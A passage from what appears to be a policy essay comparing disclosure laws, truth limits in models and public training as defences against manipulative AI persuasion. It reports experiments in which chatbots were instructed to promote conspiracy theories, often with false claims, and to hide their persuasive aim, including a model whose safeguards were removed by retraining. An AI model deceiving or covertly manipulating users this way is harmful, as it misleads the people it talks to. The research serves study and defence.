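Although the law would place the duty on the operator, intent disclosure works by informing the user, much as Orchinik and Rand's warnings did. The effects are similar in size, at about 50 and 48 percent. The main difference is that a disclosure arrives with the conversation, so it avoids most of the problems of uptake, decay and transfer that weaken training. However, people may start to ignore it after seeing it many times.

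The EU already requires political advertisements to name their sponsors and, if they use personal data for targeting, to explain how. Those rules don't cover chatbots. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* proposes using them as a model, and argues that disclosures should be binding and open to audit because an operator could otherwise misreport its aim.

The experiment leaves open how well disclosure would work in practice. The disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim, and it is unclear how much of the effect came from learning about that concealment. A campaign that had to publish its instructions would presumably delete that embarrassing line, and the disclosure might then have less effect. Participants also had to chat for at least two rounds. In real life, some people would leave as soon as they read the disclosure, so disclosure could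 protect people more than the experiment suggests.

Disclosure also has a drawback for honest persuaders. People who saw the chatbot's aim felt colder toward it and found the campaign's methods less acceptable. A health agency that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination could get the same reaction. The experiment didn't test whether people still accepted good arguments after reading the disclosure.

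### Limits built into the model

Developers can also restrict what a model argues. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. The table shows the results when the researchers told the AI to argue for the theory.

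| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 points |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
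| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference to how readily or how effectively it promoted conspiracy theories. With or without them, it was about as good at talking people out of the theories as into them, lowering belief by 12 to 13 points when it argued against them, so debunking had no clear advantage on average.

Instructing the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments reduced its effect when promoting a theory by about two-thirds, while its effect when arguing against one stayed at about 11 points. Few studies of training have shown such a clear result.

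The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15 percent of conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it while laying out the facts. In those conversations, belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model argued for the theory as instructed, but its arguments were weaker. Costello and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the refusals. However, a rough calculation from their averages suggests that belief still rose by about 7.8 points when the model complied, compared with 11.9 for standard GPT-4o. On that estimate, weaker arguments explain slightly more than half of the improvement.

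GPT-5.2 did better still without being told to be accurate. The researchers had explicitly allowed it and the three other newer models to invent evidence, but it argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations and declined to take part in another 15.6 percent. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, though the other three models mostly complied. Models released since then may behave differently.

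Requiring a chatbot to be accurate doesn't prevent it from misleading people with true statements. GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points when told to be accurate, even though only 5.9 percent of its claims were false. It could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them. For example, a chatbot could truthfully say that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens and now refuses to release certain files. A fact-checker would find both claims accurate, but they wouldn't show that the files describe another experiment.

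A model that refuses to promote conspiracy theories may still campaign for a policy. GPT-5.6 Terra, a later model from the developer of GPT-5.2, followed instructions to argue for a policy and conceal that it was doing so. People legitimately use AI to make the case for a policy, so this isn't necessarily a failure, but it means a developer's safeguards against falsehood won't protect voters from one-sided advocacy.

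Such safeguards also give developers some power to decide what counts as true. An AI fact-checker rated 91 percent of the participants' theories as false and 2 percent as true, so a model that refused to argue for them would rarely suppress a true claim. Claims about the effects of a new tax are much less settled, and a model that refused to argue for the less popular view could deprive people of good arguments.

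Corrections are another remedy. After the first experiment, people who had heard the case for their theory were told that the AI had misled them, and in a second conversation an AI rebutted the false claims. Their belief dropped by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it started. Regulators could perhaps require operators to send corrections to everyone their chatbots had misled. But the corrections in the experiment came immediately, whereas a regulator would take months. People would also have to read the corrections, and someone would have to know what the chatbot had told each of them.

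### How a dishonest operator gets around the rules

The operators most likely to manipulate people are also the least likely to follow the rules. An operator that is based abroad or hard to identify can leave out a required disclosure. It can also publish a misleading one, such as "This assistant helps you find the right supplement," without mentioning that the assistant recommends only one company's products.

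Limits in a model are just as easy to avoid if the operator can choose another model. If GPT-5.2 refused a request, the operator could have used any of the other three models in the experiment. A developer's safeguards protect users of its own assistant, but they reduce the supply of AI persuaders only if other capable models have similar safeguards.

Downloadable models are harder to regulate. Costello and colleagues used GPT-4o after further training had removed almost all of its safeguards. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can look for such tampering and cut off the customer. But once people can download a model, they can retrain it in private, and the developer can't take it back.

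Regulators will also find many violations hard to detect, because conversations are private and victims may not complain. Most people liked the secretly biased assistants that Sabour and colleagues tested, and people in the conspiracy experiments rated the AI that promoted a theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it. A regulator that waits for complaints would hear mostly about clumsy manipulation. To find the rest, it would need to test chatbots itself, for example by posing as a customer, or have the power to inspect the instructions operators give them.

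Disclosure rules could make dishonest chatbots more persuasive. If people get used to seeing an intent disclosure on every persuasive chatbot, they may assume that one without a disclosure is neutral. No experiment seems to have tested this. Training could support disclosure laws by teaching people that a chatbot without a disclosure may still have an agenda.

### The approaches side by side

The table compares training with the two AI-side measures that researchers have tested. Nobody appears to have measured how much the AI Act's bans reduce manipulation.

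| | Training people | Disclosing intent | Accuracy limits in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of effect | 48% less persuasion right after a warning; uncertain for courses | About 50% less persuasion | About two-thirds less when promoting conspiracy theories; GPT-5.2 lowered belief in them |
| Durability | Usually fades within weeks without practice | Arrives with each chat, but people may start to ignore it | Lasts as long as the developer keeps the limit |
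| Coverage | People who complete the training, whatever chatbot they use | Everyone who talks to a chatbot whose operator complies | Everyone who uses that model |
| Speed | Days for a warning, decades for schools to reach most adults | Probably years to pass and enforce a law | Quick for an instruction, slower for retraining |
| Cost | Rises with the number of people and repeats | Low for operators; regulators also need money for audits | Mostly falls on developers, with little extra cost per user |
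| Side effects | Can make people resist good arguments | Hurts the reputation of open campaigns; may also weaken good arguments | Lets developers decide what is true; left sound persuasion intact in one experiment |
| Against a hostile operator | Still gives some protection | Fails if the operator lies or ignores the duty | Fails if the operator uses another model or removes the limit |

The experiments used different models, topics and participants, so small differences in effect size mean little. Training and regulation differ more in coverage. The hypothetical training program described earlier lowered AI's average influence across the population by only 3.6 percent, because few people completed it and its effect faded. If disclosure halves persuasion, requiring it in about 7 percent of persuasive conversations would achieve the same average reduction.

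That average hides an important weakness, because honest operators are the most likely to comply. Imagine 1,000 persuasive conversations, 200 of them misleading. Suppose that operators disclose their intent in 800 of the 1,000, but in only 50 of the misleading ones. If disclosure halves persuasion whether or not the chatbot is right, the results are lopsided:

- **Misleading conversations:** (50 × 0.5) / 200 = 12.5 percent less influence
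- **Sound conversations:** (750 × 0.5) / 800 ≈ 47 percent less influence

In this example, the duty would reduce good persuasion far more than bad. The result depends on invented numbers, and after reading a disclosure, people may discount a sound argument less than a misleading one. But the example shows why a duty to disclose intent needs serious enforcement against those who evade it. Training has a more even effect because a trained person can use a skill on any chatbot, although 3.6 percent is a small reduction in either kind of influence.

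Training and regulation together probably have less effect than the sum of their separate effects. People who can already see a chatbot's agenda disclosed on the screen learn little from a warning that chatbots may have one. Training is more likely to add to the effect of regulation if it covers what disclosures and accuracy limits leave out, such as looking for the other side's case even when every claim is true.

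General education doesn't seem to replace either approach. Costello and colleagues found that more educated people were only slightly more resistant to AI persuasion. Trust in AI mattered more, but people who trusted AI less were harder to persuade in both directions. Simply teaching people to distrust AI would therefore also make it harder for AI to talk them out of a false belief.

### Who should be responsible?

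Some behavioral scientists object even to effective measures aimed at individuals, because these may distract from the need for regulation. Herzog and Hertwig, who support boosting, summarize a version of this argument by Nick Chater and George Loewenstein. In this version, companies pursuing profit helped cause problems such as obesity, opioid addiction and misinformation, then avoided regulation by presenting them as problems of individual weakness, to be solved by changing individual behavior.

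Herzog and Hertwig give two examples of industries emphasizing individual responsibility. The fossil-fuel lobby promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint, which shifted attention from the industry's emissions to people's own habits. Credit card companies pushed for financial literacy lessons in schools, which critics saw as an attempt to avoid regulation. An AI company could do the same by funding AI literacy courses while lobbying against a requirement to disclose what its chatbots are designed to achieve. The courses might be good, but the company would still benefit from teaching people to blame themselves when a chatbot misleads them.

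Training can appeal to governments too. *Moving from nudging to boosting* (Hertwig, Michie and colleagues, 2025) argues that nudges appeal to politicians partly because they avoid a fight with industry. It cites a study of 11 countries that tried to tax sugary drinks, all of which faced energetic lobbying and criticism. It also argues that treating poverty or ill health as a failure of individual decision-making draws attention away from causes that governments could address. The paper aims this criticism at nudging and offers boosting as the alternative, but a voluntary course on AI persuasion would be just as convenient for a government that wanted to avoid regulating AI companies.

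Herzog and Hertwig accept that others can misuse boosting in this way and that boosting can increase inequality. They reply that competent citizens are a "first line of response" while slower, systemic measures are developed, and that boosting and systemic measures can support each other. For example, financial literacy can lead more people to use incentives to save. Similarly, an intent disclosure may help more if people already understand that an advocate can mislead them with accurate facts.

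The record of AI legislation supports the claim that regulation is slower. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its chatbot disclosure duty applied only two years later, whereas a public warning could go out within days. Lawmakers also acknowledged in the July amendments that national authorities had been slow to set up parts of the system.

The case for training is weaker when compared with technical limits. Researchers made GPT-4o more accurate just by changing its instructions. If a developer can fix a problem that quickly, it makes little sense to start by training the public. Trained users are more like a last line of defense for when an operator has ignored the law and chosen a model without safeguards.

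The philosopher Luc Bovens has raised a different objection, that better-informed people may make choices that undermine public health. His example is an infographic on the benefits of breast cancer screening, which could lead fewer women to attend. Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) answer in *A reply to Luc Bovens* that the infographic leaves out false positives, so it doesn't give women enough information to decide. They also argue that people with different preferences should make such trade-offs for themselves.

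This disagreement matters for AI persuasion because training would also make people harder for well-meaning institutions to steer. A woman who has learned natural frequencies might ask a health agency's chatbot about false alarms and then decide against screening. The training has succeeded in that case, even if the agency misses its screening target. It would not be a success if she refused because a course had made her suspicious of every chatbot.

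Bovens also seemed to suggest that supporters of boosting opposed measures such as seatbelt laws and tobacco taxes. Hertwig and colleagues deny this and describe boosting as one tool among many. They add that laws restricting companies "don't just happen; they are fought for", so citizens need to be able to act together. A course on AI persuasion could therefore teach people how to report a deceptive chatbot and what the law requires of its operator.

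The main factual question in this dispute is whether training makes people less willing to support regulation. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI persuasion, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* offers weak evidence that informing people could increase their support. Participants who learned what the chatbot was trying to do supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it than those who saw only the AI label. However, they had only read a disclosure about one campaign, whereas a training course might make people feel responsible for protecting themselves. Researchers could test the distraction argument directly by telling some participants about a new AI literacy program and then asking all of them how strictly governments should regulate persuasive chatbots.
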